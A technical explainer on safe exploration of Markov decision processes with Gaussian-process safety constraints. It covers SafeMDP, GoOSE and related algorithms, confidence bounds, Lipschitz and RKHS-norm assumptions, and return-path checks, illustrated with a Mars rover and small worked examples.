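# Safe exploration of Markov decision processes with Gaussian-process safety constraints

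## The problem and the assumptions that make it solvable

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown environment without doing serious harm along the way. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or the program that steers it, learns by acting and observing the results. With most reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent learns from mistakes by trying an action, receiving a low score, and trying that action less often. This works well in simulation but badly on a machine that a single mistake can destroy. A family of algorithms that began with SafeMDP in 2016 addresses one version of the problem, in which the agent has to explore a map of states without knowing which ones are dangerous.

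The usual example is a rover on Mars. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, modelled theirs on the Mars Science Laboratory, whose operators on Earth faced a signal delay of 16.6 minutes. At top speed the rover could cover about 20 metres before new instructions arrived, so it had to choose that part of its route itself. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), which introduced SafeMDP, used the same rover and took 30 degrees as the steepest slope it can climb. If the rover tries a steeper slope, it fails and may be damaged. The experiments used a more cautious limit of 25 degrees.

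### The setting

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for which state each action leads to. Here the set of states is finite and the rule, written f(s, a), is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. In the Mars experiment, each state is a one-metre square of ground, and the actions are up, down, left and right.

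An ordinary MDP also has a reward r, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Safe exploration adds a safety value q(s) for each state and a threshold h, and a state is safe if q(s) ≥ h. The agent knows the states, the rule f and the threshold, but not q. Every state it passes through must be safe, so high safety values in some states cannot make up for a value below h in another.

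In any state s_t it visits, the agent can take a noisy reading y_t = q(s_t) + ω_t, where the error ω_t has mean zero and variance σ². The index t counts readings, not moves, which are usually far more numerous because the agent has to cross familiar states to reach the next state worth measuring.

On Mars, assuming that the agent knows f only means treating the planet as flat, so that "right" leads to the square on the right whatever the terrain. All the uncertainty about the terrain is in q. Because steepness depends on the step taken, Turchetta and colleagues add a state for every action, which the agent passes through on its way to the next square, and assign the safety value to that state. For a step from s to s′, the value is the difference in height, H(s) − H(s′), which must be at least −tan 25° metres. The rover may therefore climb at most about 47 centimetres per one-metre step, but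 it may descend as steeply as it likes. It can enter a crater by permitted steps and then have no permitted step out, so avoiding such traps requires checking return paths as well as individual states.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a rover that may skid, but still assumes that the probability of each outcome is known and that the agent can always observe its state.

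### Why the agent needs a head start

If the agent knew nothing about q, its starting state and every state next to it could be unsafe. The algorithms therefore begin with a safe seed S_0, a set of states already known to be safe. The agent must also be able to get from any state in the seed to any other without leaving the seed. A single safe state with an action that leads back to itself is enough.

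A seed alone does not let the agent explore any further, however. Even if it measures every state in S_0 perfectly, it learns nothing about a neighbour s′ just outside if q(s′) could take any value regardless of the values nearby. It would have to visit s′ to find out, and if q(s′) turned out to be below h, it would already have failed. A discontinuous safety function is the extreme case, like level ground that ends at a cliff. A better algorithm would not help, and an ordinary explorer avoids the difficulty only because it can tolerate a bad reading.

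So the agent has to assume that similar states have similar safety values. It also has to quantify this similarity, because the rover's safety depends on it.

### The Gaussian process

The algorithms do this with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines a GP as a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the GP. The safe-exploration papers set the mean function to zero. The kernel k(s, s′) gives the covariance between the values at s and s′, which measures how strongly a high value at one goes with a high value at the other.

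A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖s − s′‖²/ℓ²), which equals 1 when the two states coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length ℓ controls how quickly it falls. Functions drawn from a GP with this kernel are infinitely smooth, which is a strong assumption for terrain. Matérn kernels have an extra parameter that controls roughness, and Turchetta and colleagues used one to model the heights on Mars. By choosing a kernel, the user assumes in advance how rugged the unknown function is likely to be.

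The GP before any data is the prior. Given readings at states s_1, …, s_t, the updated distribution, or posterior, is again a GP, and its mean and variance have exact formulas:

μ_t(s) = k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(s) = k(s, s) − k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(s)

Here y_t is the list of readings, k_t(s) lists the kernel values between s and each measured state, K_t is the matrix of kernel values among the measured states, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is the prior variance k(s, s) minus an amount that depends on where the agent measured but not on the readings. The agent can therefore calculate, before taking a reading, how much that reading would reduce its uncertainty.

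In the Mars experiment, the prior standard deviation of the height was 10 metres, the length scale 14.5 metres, and the measurement error 7.5 centimetres. With these settings, a single reading leaves an uncertainty of about 7.5 centimetres at the spot itself, 0.9 metres one metre away, and 7 metres ten metres away. A step may climb only 47 centimetres, so one reading is not enough to establish that even the adjacent square is safe. That takes readings from several neighbouring squares, which together reveal the local slope.

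To judge safety from the posterior, the algorithms treat the mean plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation as the range of plausible values. The multiple must be large enough for this range to contain the true value, and how large depends on what is assumed about q.

### The norm bound and the Lipschitz constant

The posterior formulas are exact if q is drawn at random from the prior. Here the terrain is given, so q is a fixed function, and the guarantees rest instead on a condition that q must satisfy.

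Every kernel comes with its own collection of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). To build one of these functions, place a copy of the kernel, which for the kernels above is a bump, on each of some points s_1, …, s_n, multiply each bump by a positive or negative weight a_i, and add them up. The space contains all such sums and their limits. The size, or norm, of a sum follows from its weights:

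‖q‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(s_i, s_j)

A gentle hill needs a few modest bumps. A jagged function needs large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring points, and its norm is large. The RKHS norm bound B is an assumed ceiling on this quantity. (Some papers put the ceiling on the norm and others, including the SafeMDP paper, on its square.)

Assuming that q has RKHS norm at most B is different from assuming that q is a random draw from the GP. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a random draw lies outside it with probability one, because draws are slightly rougher than the functions the space contains. This problem does not arise on a finite map. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) note in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that every function on a finite set has a finite norm if the kernel is sufficiently rich. The user still has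 to supply a value for B, which is the hard part.

The Lipschitz constant L is easier to picture. It is a ceiling on how fast the safety value can change with distance:

|q(s) − q(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

The two assumptions are related. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) explains that the RKHS norm of a function is a Lipschitz constant for it when distance is measured by the kernel, as √(k(s, s) − 2k(s, s′) + k(s′, s′)). Shinde and colleagues use this to replace the two assumptions with one. Whether a norm bound B also gives a Lipschitz constant in ordinary distance depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, the kernel distance is at most √2/ℓ times the ordinary distance, so B gives a Lipschitz constant of √2·B/ℓ. For the roughest of the common Matérn kernels, exp(−‖s − s′‖/ℓ), the kernel distance grows like the square root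 of the ordinary distance near zero, and no such constant follows from B.

These numbers are hard to know for terrain that nobody has visited. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known ways of expressing the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a concrete value of B. They also ran a safe optimisation algorithm of the SafeOpt type, described below, 10,000 times on a test function with an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent. No run was unsafe with the true norm, but 1,338 were unsafe with a norm of 2.5, which was too low. A very large B also causes problems, because it makes the plausible ranges so wide that the agent may never leave its seed.

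Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety only on L and a limit on the measurement noise, because a maximum rate of change has a physical meaning and an engineer can often derive it from physics or a good simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead keeps the norm and computes a deliberate over-estimate of it from the data, noting that a Lipschitz constant is no easier to estimate. Both points seem fair. L is the better foundation when physics supplies it, but estimating it from data already requires safe places to measure.

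The rover falls in between. The useful constant limits how fast the slope changes from one step to the next. A limit on how fast the height changes would instead be a limit on the slope, which is what the rover is trying to find out. It is less obvious that a planetary scientist could vouch for a limit on how fast the slope changes.

### Two forerunners

SafeMDP combined two earlier lines of work. Moldovan and Abbeel contributed the idea that a safe agent must be able to return home. They accept an exploration policy (a rule for choosing actions) only if a rover recalled at a random moment could get home from wherever it is, using some return policy, with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98. This probability is averaged over the agent's beliefs about the terrain. Deciding whether such an exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. They therefore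 used a stricter condition that linear programming can handle. Their method first finds the best way home from every state, then the best exploration policy that keeps the chance of return high enough. Each observation changes the agent's beliefs, so the agent has to repeat the whole computation after every step. On a 50 by 100 grid, this took about 5 to 11 seconds per step, depending on the required probability, compared with 1.6 seconds without the safety constraint.

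In a simulation of a two-by-one-kilometre stretch of Mars, an explorer constrained to keep a 0.98 chance of returning learned more than twice as much about the terrain as an unconstrained one, measured by the drop in the entropy of its height model. The unconstrained explorer soon drove into a crater and stayed there.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argued against sorting states into safe and unsafe ones. When moves have random outcomes, an action that is acceptable once can be disastrous if the agent keeps repeating it, so safety is a property of the whole policy. This objection no longer applies when moves are deterministic and q does not change over time, because a path that was safe once is safe every time. This is a large part of what SafeMDP gains by assuming deterministic moves.

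The use of a GP comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues. It was applied to, among other things, spinal cord therapy, where the task is to find electrode settings that produce a strong muscle response without trying any whose response falls below a threshold. SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe, fits a GP to the responses, and tries a new setting only once the model and the Lipschitz constant together imply that its response will be above the threshold with high probability. On data from rats with spinal injuries, a standard GP method with no safety rule violated the threshold rather quickly, while SafeOpt did so only very rarely. However, a therapist can switch from any setting to any other. Sui and colleagues considered only such problems, where decisions don't change the state, and described the MDP problem of Moldovan and Abbeel as more general but without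 guarantees that exploration converges.

To get from one certified square to another, a rover has to drive over squares that are also safe, and it must not end up somewhere it cannot leave. Turchetta and colleagues kept SafeOpt's way of certifying states and added the requirement that the agent can get back. They use the GP to determine which states are safe, and then the known transition rule f to find which of those the agent can reach and leave again. Separating these steps makes the method more efficient, because the second needs only an ordinary path search over the map instead of a linear program.

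### What the method does without

Some earlier approaches to safe learning need more information from the designer than SafeMDP does. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of driving the system into a set of undesirable states, which the designer has to list in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control engineering technique that computes the region in which a system can stay safe, needs a description of the failure region and an accurate model of the system. In SafeMDP, the agent discovers where the dangerous states are from readings in the safe states around them, so it never has to enter a dangerous state to find out.

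SafeMDP also does not require a backup policy, a controller already shown to be safe that takes over when learning goes wrong. García and Fernández built their method on one. In SafeMDP the seed partly fills that role, because the agent targets a new state only if it can return from there, through states it has certified, to the region it had already cleared. Nobody has to design that route beforehand, but it is only as reliable as the certificates along it, which depend on the kernel, B and L.

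## Certifying a state before visiting it

A certificate is a calculation showing, from readings taken in other states, that q(s) is very probably at least h. The agent uses its readings to compute a range of plausible values of q for every state, then applies a rule to those ranges to decide which unvisited states to certify.

### From readings to a range

After t − 1 readings, the GP gives each state a mean μ_{t−1}(s) and a standard deviation σ_{t−1}(s). From these SafeMDP forms the interval

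Q_t(s) = [μ_{t−1}(s) − √β_t · σ_{t−1}(s), μ_{t−1}(s) + √β_t · σ_{t−1}(s)]

where the number β_t controls how cautious the agent is. Turchetta and colleagues then intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones:

C_t(s) = Q_t(s) ∩ C_{t−1}(s)

For states in the seed, C_0(s) is the interval [h, ∞), because the agent already knows they are safe. For all other states, C_0(s) is the whole number line. The confidence bounds l_t(s) and u_t(s) are the lower and upper ends of C_t(s), and the width w_t(s) is the distance between them. Because of the intersection, l_t(s) never decreases and u_t(s) never increases, so once certified, a state stays certified.

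Suppose the map is a row of cells one metre apart, with threshold h = 0. The kernel is the squared exponential exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the form Shinde and colleagues use, which has a 2 in the denominator that the version given earlier lacks. The length scale ℓ is 2 metres, the prior variance is 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent starts in cell 0, measures 1.5, and uses the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as its range. In cell 1, which it has not visited, the mean is 1.31 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the range is 0.35 to 2.27.

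The agent now drives to cell 1 and measures 0.3. The new interval there runs from 0.15 to 0.54. Its intersection with the earlier interval runs from 0.35 to 0.54, so the lower bound stays at 0.35. The intersection contains the true value if both intervals do. The safety proof therefore needs the intervals for every state and every t to contain their true values simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. If one interval misses the true value, C_t excludes that value for the rest of the run. If the reading in cell 1 had been 0, the new interval would have run from −0.14 to 0.25, and the intersection would have been empty.

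### Two rules for certification

SafeMDP's theory certifies a state s if some state s′ in the safe-and-returnable set of the previous round, Ŝ_{t−1}, satisfies

l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

If s′ is in the safe-and-returnable set, it certifies every state s within a distance of (l_t(s′) − h)/L, because q(s′) is at least l_t(s′) and q can drop by at most L per unit of distance, which keeps q(s) at or above h. A state can also certify itself, since its distance from itself is zero.

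The alternative is to skip L and certify s whenever its own lower bound is high enough, l_t(s) ≥ h. Here the kernel alone carries the information from one state to the next. With one reading of 1.5 in cell 0 and L = 0.5, the two rules give these lower bounds:

| Cell | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound from the GP | Lower bound from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
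| 1 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.21 |

The Lipschitz rule certifies cells 1 and 2, and the direct rule certifies only cell 1.

The Lipschitz rule reaches further here because L = 0.5 is a stronger assumption than the kernel implies. For functions drawn from this GP, the slope at any point has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, or 0.5 per metre, so it is steeper than L allows about a third of the time. Under the GP, cell 2 has a 13 per cent chance of being unsafe, yet the Lipschitz rule certifies it. With L = 1, which is two standard deviations of slope, the Lipschitz bounds become 0.29 and −0.71, almost the same as the direct ones.

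One way to keep the two assumptions consistent is to use the norm bound B as L and measure distance with the kernel, as described earlier. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) does this for GoOSE, a successor to SafeMDP that explores only as far as a given goal requires. In the row of cells, B has to be at least about 1.3, because with a prior variance of 1 a function's norm is never smaller than its largest value. With B = 1.5 and kernel distances of 0.48 and 0.89, the lower bounds are 0.56 for cell 1 and −0.04 for cell 2, so only cell 1 passes.

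Shinde and colleagues use the same rule but require an extra margin ε to allow for noise. Neither the direct rule nor the Lipschitz rule covers the ground between two states. If q is exactly h at both ends of a step of length d, it could fall as much as L·d/2 below h in the middle. For continuous maps, Shinde and colleagues therefore raise the threshold by L·d/2, which is 0.25 in the row of cells. Cell 1 still passes under the direct rule, and cell 2 still passes under the Lipschitz rule with L = 0.5.

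### How many standard deviations

Everything so far used two standard deviations, and the guarantee depends on whether that is enough. For SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues take their multiplier from a theorem by Srinivas and colleagues on bandit problems, where the agent can try any option at any time:

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

Here B is an upper bound on the squared norm, and γ_t is the information capacity, the most that t noisy readings can reveal about q under the chosen kernel. For B = 1, γ_t = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1.3 million and its square root is about 1,150.

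An interval of 1,150 standard deviations is too wide to be useful. In the row of cells, the lower bound in cell 0 after one reading would be about −113. To certify cell 1 by the Lipschitz rule, the agent would have to read cell 0 many more than 13,000 times, because β_t grows with each reading. The theorem also requires that the noise never exceed σ, whereas the SafeMDP model has Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

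For GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues use a later result by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

β_t^{1/2} = B + 4σ √(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ))

With the same numbers and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 2.5. The improvement is enormous, but there are two problems with it.

The smaller one is notation. The paper's theorem defines β^{1/2}, but its interval is μ ± βσ, without the square root. Taken literally, the formula requires squaring 2.5, which puts the bounds about 6.2 standard deviations from the mean. In Chowdhury and Gopalan's result, the right-hand side of the definition multiplies the standard deviation directly, so the intended multiplier is presumably 2.5.

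The other problem is more serious. According to Fiedler and colleagues, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound requires the GP's noise variance to be at least 1. GoOSE's GP uses the actual noise variance, which is 0.01 in this example. Raising the GP's value to 1 would satisfy the condition but give each reading much less weight. After a reading of 1.5, the mean in cell 0 would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.71. The value 2.5 standard deviations below the mean would be about −1.0, so the agent could not use its own reading to certify the cell it is standing in.

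Fiedler and colleagues also give a formula that works for small noise variances. If the GP's noise variance λ is at most 1 and matches the real noise, it reduces to

β_t = B + √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

and this β multiplies the standard deviation directly. The determinant comes from the readings the agent has actually taken, so nobody has to work out γ_t. The logarithm is at most 2γ_t, so with γ = 10 and B = 1 the multiplier is at most about 6.1. That is well above 2.5, but an agent can work with it.

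In the row of cells, with one reading and B = 1.5, the formula gives a multiplier of about 4.8 standard deviations. The direct rule then certifies nothing, since the lower bound in cell 1 falls to −0.97. The Lipschitz rule with L = 0.5 still certifies cells 1 and 2, though cell 2 passes by only 0.01. It multiplies the uncertainty in the measured cell, while the direct rule multiplies the much larger uncertainty in the cell being certified. So if L is known, the Lipschitz rule works far better with a rigorous multiplier.

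### What the implementations do

Published experiments use neither a rigorous multiplier nor the Lipschitz rule to certify states. In the SafeMDP simulation on Mars, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 and certified states directly from Q_t, using L only to choose where to measure next. In the GoOSE experiments, they fixed β at 3 and dropped L, because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function. When Q_t is used without the intersection, a state can lose its certificate after a later measurement.

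It is unclear how many standard deviations the SafeMDP experiment used. Under the paper's formula, β = 2 means √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations. SafeMDP's *API Documentation* lists beta only as an optional setting, which doesn't resolve this. Two clues suggest that the experiment used two standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues set the accuracy ε to β times the noise standard deviation, which makes most sense if β counts standard deviations, and Fiedler and colleagues read it that way. If a state's lower bound is exactly at the threshold, the GP gives it a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe if the bound uses two standard deviations, and 7.9 per cent if it uses 1.4.

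Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed β aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They chose it because, under a guarantee over many steps, each step beyond known ground uses up some of the allowed failure probability. Suppose an agent entered 525 states, the number of iterations in the SafeMDP experiment, and each state was an independent risk with its lower confidence bound exactly at the safety limit. The agent would almost certainly fail at least once if the bound were two standard deviations below the mean, and about half the time if it were three. Real runs are much safer than this, because most of the states an agent crosses are well above the limit and errors in neighbouring states tend to be correlated, but the method doesn't quantify how much safer.

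Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a confidence band with a fixed multiplier fails. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the function left the two-standard-deviation band somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The spread between functions was larger than this average, so the band was fairly reliable for some functions and nearly useless for others. They then ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one such function 10,000 times, and it evaluated at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of the runs.

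This test was demanding because they set the threshold only slightly below the function's average value, which made a large part of the domain unsafe. A rover on mostly flat ground has an easier time. But the set-up alone does not explain the result. The multiplier in the rigorous formula is always larger than B, so two standard deviations are too few for a function of norm 10. Shinde and colleagues treat a sufficiently large fixed β as adequate because it worked in the SafeMDP and GoOSE experiments. Those experiments show that a fixed β can work, but not how to choose it for untested terrain.

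Shinde and colleagues also let a stuck agent multiply β by 0.99 repeatedly until a new state passes or β reaches a set minimum. In the row of cells under the direct rule, 57 such reductions would lower the multiplier from 2 to about 1.13 and certify cell 2, which has a 13 per cent chance of being unsafe. They suggest reporting the reduced β to the user before the agent moves. This seems essential, because an agent that lowers β whenever it gets stuck has no fixed level of safety.

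### Is the Lipschitz constant ever known?

Several of these weaknesses came up in the NeurIPS reviews of the 2016 SafeMDP paper by Turchetta and colleagues. One anonymous reviewer doubted that the algorithm would be very useful in practice, because L is rarely known beforehand and choosing the highest possible value makes exploration slow. In the row of cells, for example, with L = 2 the reading in cell 0 certifies nothing beyond 0.64 metres, so the agent never leaves that cell.

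The experiments avoid L by certifying states directly from the GP, but setting the length scale still requires knowing how fast q can change. Shinde and colleagues warn that the settings must also ensure that states far from any reading are classified as unsafe, because the GP falls back on its prior there. In the row of cells, a distant unmeasured cell has a lower bound of −2, so if the threshold were −3 instead of 0, the direct rule would certify the entire row before the agent took any readings.

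GoOSE's Mars experiment comes close to certifying every slope before measuring any. The prior standard deviation for the steepness of the ground was centred on tan 10°, about 0.18, and the threshold was −0.47, which corresponds to a 25-degree slope. With a prior mean of zero, a lower bound three standard deviations below the mean is −0.53, so unmeasured slopes are not certified. With two standard deviations, the bound would be −0.35, and every slope on the map would be certified. The Lipschitz rule cannot fail like this, because it certifies only states within a definite distance of one already known to be safe.

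Fiedler and colleagues, who prefer to base safety on L and a noise limit, put that preference into an algorithm called LoSBO. If the agent reads y in state s′ and the noise never exceeds E, the algorithm certifies s when

y − E − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

With E = 0.3, the reading of 1.5 certifies cells 1 and 2. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain, not just probable. β affects only where the agent looks next, so the user can adjust it freely. However, the rule uses one reading at a time, so averaging many readings does not help, and the method loses SafeOpt's proof that exploration eventually covers everything it safely can. LoSBO is also an algorithm for optimisation, where there are no paths to check. If L is trustworthy and the sensor's error is bounded, I expect its certification rule to carry over to maps easily, because the check for return paths needs only a set of certified states.

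Work from 2025 does not settle which assumption to prefer. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while that safety depends on a numerical norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* over-estimates the norm from data and gives a safety proof for its algorithm. That estimate could in principle serve as B in the determinant formula above, but the multiplier would still exceed B, so an agent using the direct rule would move slowly.

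### Obstacles and jumps

The same reviewer pointed out that many safety functions have no finite Lipschitz constant L. For example, a robot that hits a wall, or an arm that reaches its joint limit, goes abruptly from safe to unsafe. As with the cliff mentioned earlier, no choice of L or kernel can account for such a jump.

Sometimes the designer can avoid the problem by measuring something that changes gradually before the failure. The distance to the nearest obstacle changes by at most one metre per metre travelled, so a robot that can sense this distance can use it as a safety value with L = 1. Shinde and colleagues similarly use a bottle's tilt angle as the safety value for a robot arm that pushes bottles across a table, and they assume a finite L only while that angle is within the safe range. This helps if the angle grows steadily up to the limit. But the assumption does not rule out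 a bottle going from nearly upright to falling at a slight touch, and the certificate fails in that case.

Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, replace the smooth safety function with the assumption that an agent cannot leave an unsafe state, such as a crash. Any state from which the agent can return to a known safe state must therefore be safe. Before each action, their method simulates the action and searches for a sequence of further actions that leads back to within a small distance of the current state. If the search finds none, the agent does not take the action.

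In a test with a simulated vehicle among fifteen obstacles and 300,000 random ten-step trajectories, the method never classified an unsafe state as safe. However, it rejected safe states 264,064 times with a tolerance of 0.075 for the return, and 27,974 times with a tolerance of 0.15. The method no longer depends on smoothness, but the simulator has to contain the obstacles, so it suits a factory robot better than a rover exploring unmapped ground.

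### Guessing the hyperparameters

When the terrain is unknown, safety depends a good deal on the length scale and noise level the agent assumes. If the agent in the row of cells assumed a length scale of 4 metres instead of 2, the direct rule would certify cell 2 with a lower bound of 0.35. If the true length scale is 2 metres, that cell has a 13 per cent chance of being unsafe. With an assumed length scale of 1 metre, the agent would certify nothing outside cell 0.

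Turchetta and colleagues report that, because of the one-metre grid, they had to tune SafeMDP's settings to achieve both safety and satisfactory exploration. A rover that gets one attempt cannot tune by trial and error. The GoOSE experiments used a more convincing procedure, in which Turchetta and colleagues started from a broad guess about Martian terrain and refined it for each site with 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations. On a real mission, these measurements could come from satellite images, so the rover would not have to drive anywhere unsafe to collect them. Choosing the settings is harder when no such outside data exist. An earlier method gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound until the model is rich enough to contain the true function, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that this method has no safety guarantee and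 no way of telling when the model has become rich enough.

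## Making sure there is a way in and a way back

A certificate covers only one state, so it cannot rule out a trap like the crater described earlier. Before SafeMDP picks a certified state as a target, it also checks that the agent can get there safely and get back.

One anonymous reviewer of the 2016 paper by Turchetta and colleagues saw no need for the second check, asking why an agent that is always in a safe state must be able to return to safe states. If every move from the agent's current safe state leads to a state without a certificate, an agent that has to move could fail at the next step. An agent that can wait, as a parked rover can, stays safe forever but never measures anything new.

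A rover that could not climb back out of a crater with a wide, flat floor could still drive around in it indefinitely, always with another certified square ahead, so safety alone would not rule out entering. Requiring a return path is therefore stricter than necessary for safety, but it lets the agent go on exploring the rest of the map. Shinde and colleagues give this reason for their own return condition. Their version for continuous maps drops the condition and so loses the guarantee that the agent completes its task.

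### The reach and return operators

Let X be a set of states that the agent can already move around in. The one-step reach operator adds every state that a single action from X leads to:

R^reach(X) = X ∪ {s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in X and some action a}

The one-step return operator works in the other direction. Given a set S of certified states, it adds to X those members of S from which a single action leads back into X:

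R^ret(S, X) = X ∪ {s in S : f(s, a) is in X for some action a}

Returning to X often takes more than one step, so SafeMDP applies the return operator again with the enlarged set in place of X. The second pass adds certified states two steps from X, the third adds those three steps away, and this continues until a pass adds nothing. The result, written R̄^ret(S, X), contains exactly the states from which the agent can reach X without leaving S. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so the number of passes needed cannot exceed the number of states.

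Turchetta and colleagues define the safe-and-returnable set as the states that pass all the checks at once:

Ŝ_t = S_t ∩ R^reach(Ŝ_{t−1}) ∩ R̄^ret(S_t, Ŝ_{t−1})

The process starts from the seed, with Ŝ_0 = S_0.

The way into a certified state must be a single step from Ŝ_{t−1}, so the agent passes through no intermediate states. The way back can have any length and may run through many states that the agent has never visited, all of which must be certified before it sets out.

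The return check also affects certification. Under the Lipschitz rule, only states in Ŝ_{t−1} can certify others, so a certified state with no way back cannot be used to certify its neighbours, even if the GP gives it a high lower bound. Safety doesn't require this restriction, because a lower bound at one state also bounds nearby values from below, whether or not the agent can visit that state. But the restriction matches the benchmark in the completeness proof, where certificates also spread only from states the agent can use. The direct rule has no such restriction.

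### Six states worked by hand

Take six states, A to F, with the following links:

- A and B lead to each other.
- B leads down a drop to C. C leads only to D, and D leads to A.
- A leads to F, F leads to E, and E leads to A. There is no other way into E.

The seed contains only A. Suppose readings in A have certified B, C and E, but not D or F. E can be certified when F is not, because certification depends on distance and readings, not on the links between states. For example, E might be just across a ditch from A, while F is further away on the only route around the ditch. A later reading in B certifies D in time for round 3.

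| Round | Certified set S_t | Within one step of Ŝ_{t−1} | Can return to Ŝ_{t−1} through S_t | Ŝ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, E | A, B, F | A, B, E | A, B |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, F | A, B, E | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, F | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |

In round 2, C has a certificate and lies one step from B, but the agent could get trapped there because C's only exit leads to D, which might be unsafe. C therefore fails the return check, and the agent stays out of it. Once D has a certificate, the return operator needs two passes to find a way back from C. The first adds D, which leads to A, and the second adds C, which leads to D.

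C enters the set in round 3. D fails only the reach check in that round, because it is two steps from B and C was not in the set when the round began. D enters in round 4.

E always passes the return check because it leads straight back to A, but it never enters Ŝ_t. Only F leads to E, and F cannot join without a certificate. If a later reading certified F, F would enter in the next update and E in the one after that.

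### One step per round, or all at once

D had to wait a round although nothing about it was in doubt. GoOSE, by Turchetta and colleagues, removes this delay. In each round it certifies what it can, runs the reach and return checks over paths of any length, then certifies again from the enlarged set, repeating until nothing changes. In the six-state example, it adds C and D together in round 3.

GoOSE saves more rounds on longer paths. Suppose the lower bound at each state in a chain of m states is high enough to certify the next. SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to certify the whole chain, and GoOSE needs one. For a chain of ten states, SafeMDP needs nine rounds. Because it takes a reading in every round, the rover may have to drive somewhere and measure each time, even though the existing bounds are already enough to certify the chain.

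Repeated certification helps only where the GP is already fairly confident about states the agent has not visited. In the row of cells from the previous section, the Lipschitz rule with L = 0.5 certifies cells 1 and 2 after the reading of 1.5 in cell 0. SafeMDP then adds only cell 1 to its safe-and-returnable set, while GoOSE adds both. Repeating the certification from these two cells adds no more. The GP's own lower bound is 0.35 in cell 1, which certifies only states within 0.7 metres, and it is below the threshold in cell 2. Passing a Lipschitz bound from cell to cell cannot help either, because the deductions L · d add up to at least as much as a single deduction from cell 0.

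The one-step rule can also leave SafeMDP unfinished, because its published loop stops when no state in Ŝ_t could certify anything further. If the row had only three cells, that one reading would certify all of them, and the loop would stop in the same round with cell 2 still outside Ŝ_t. Turchetta and colleagues say that SafeMDP and GoOSE should end up with the same set by the time both are sure to have converged. This holds only if SafeMDP keeps updating Ŝ_t after it has run out of things to measure, which would be easy to add because the update needs no new readings.

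GoOSE's formulas also contain a slip. In the appendix, the repeated reach operator follows links through any state, certified or not. Taken literally, it gets from A to F and from F to E, and the formula admits E because E has a certificate and a way back. This is clearly unintended, since the main text excludes states with no safe path to them. An agent that plans its route through certified states would find no path to E, so the error would stall the agent without endangering it.

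Shinde and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every step of the arrival path to land in a state that has already passed the return check. When moves are deterministic, it is enough for each step to land in a certified state, because a certified state that leads to one with a way home also has a way home through it. This shortcut does not work when moves are random.

### Why a path always exists

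The agent has to move from one measurement to the next, so every state in Ŝ_t must be reachable from every other. Lemma 2 of the SafeMDP paper guarantees a path inside the certified set S_t from any state in Ŝ_t to any other, provided the seed is not empty and its states are connected to one another.

The proof builds the path from s to s′ in three pieces. The first leads from s back to the seed. Because s passed the return check, it has a path through S_t to some state in Ŝ_{t−1}. That state passed the check one round earlier, so it has a path through S_{t−1} to Ŝ_{t−2}, and so on back to the seed. The second piece joins two seed states, which the assumption about the seed allows. The third leads from the seed to s′ in at most t steps, because s′ is at most one step from some state in Ŝ_{t−1}, which is at most one step from some state in Ŝ_{t−2}, and so on back to the seed.

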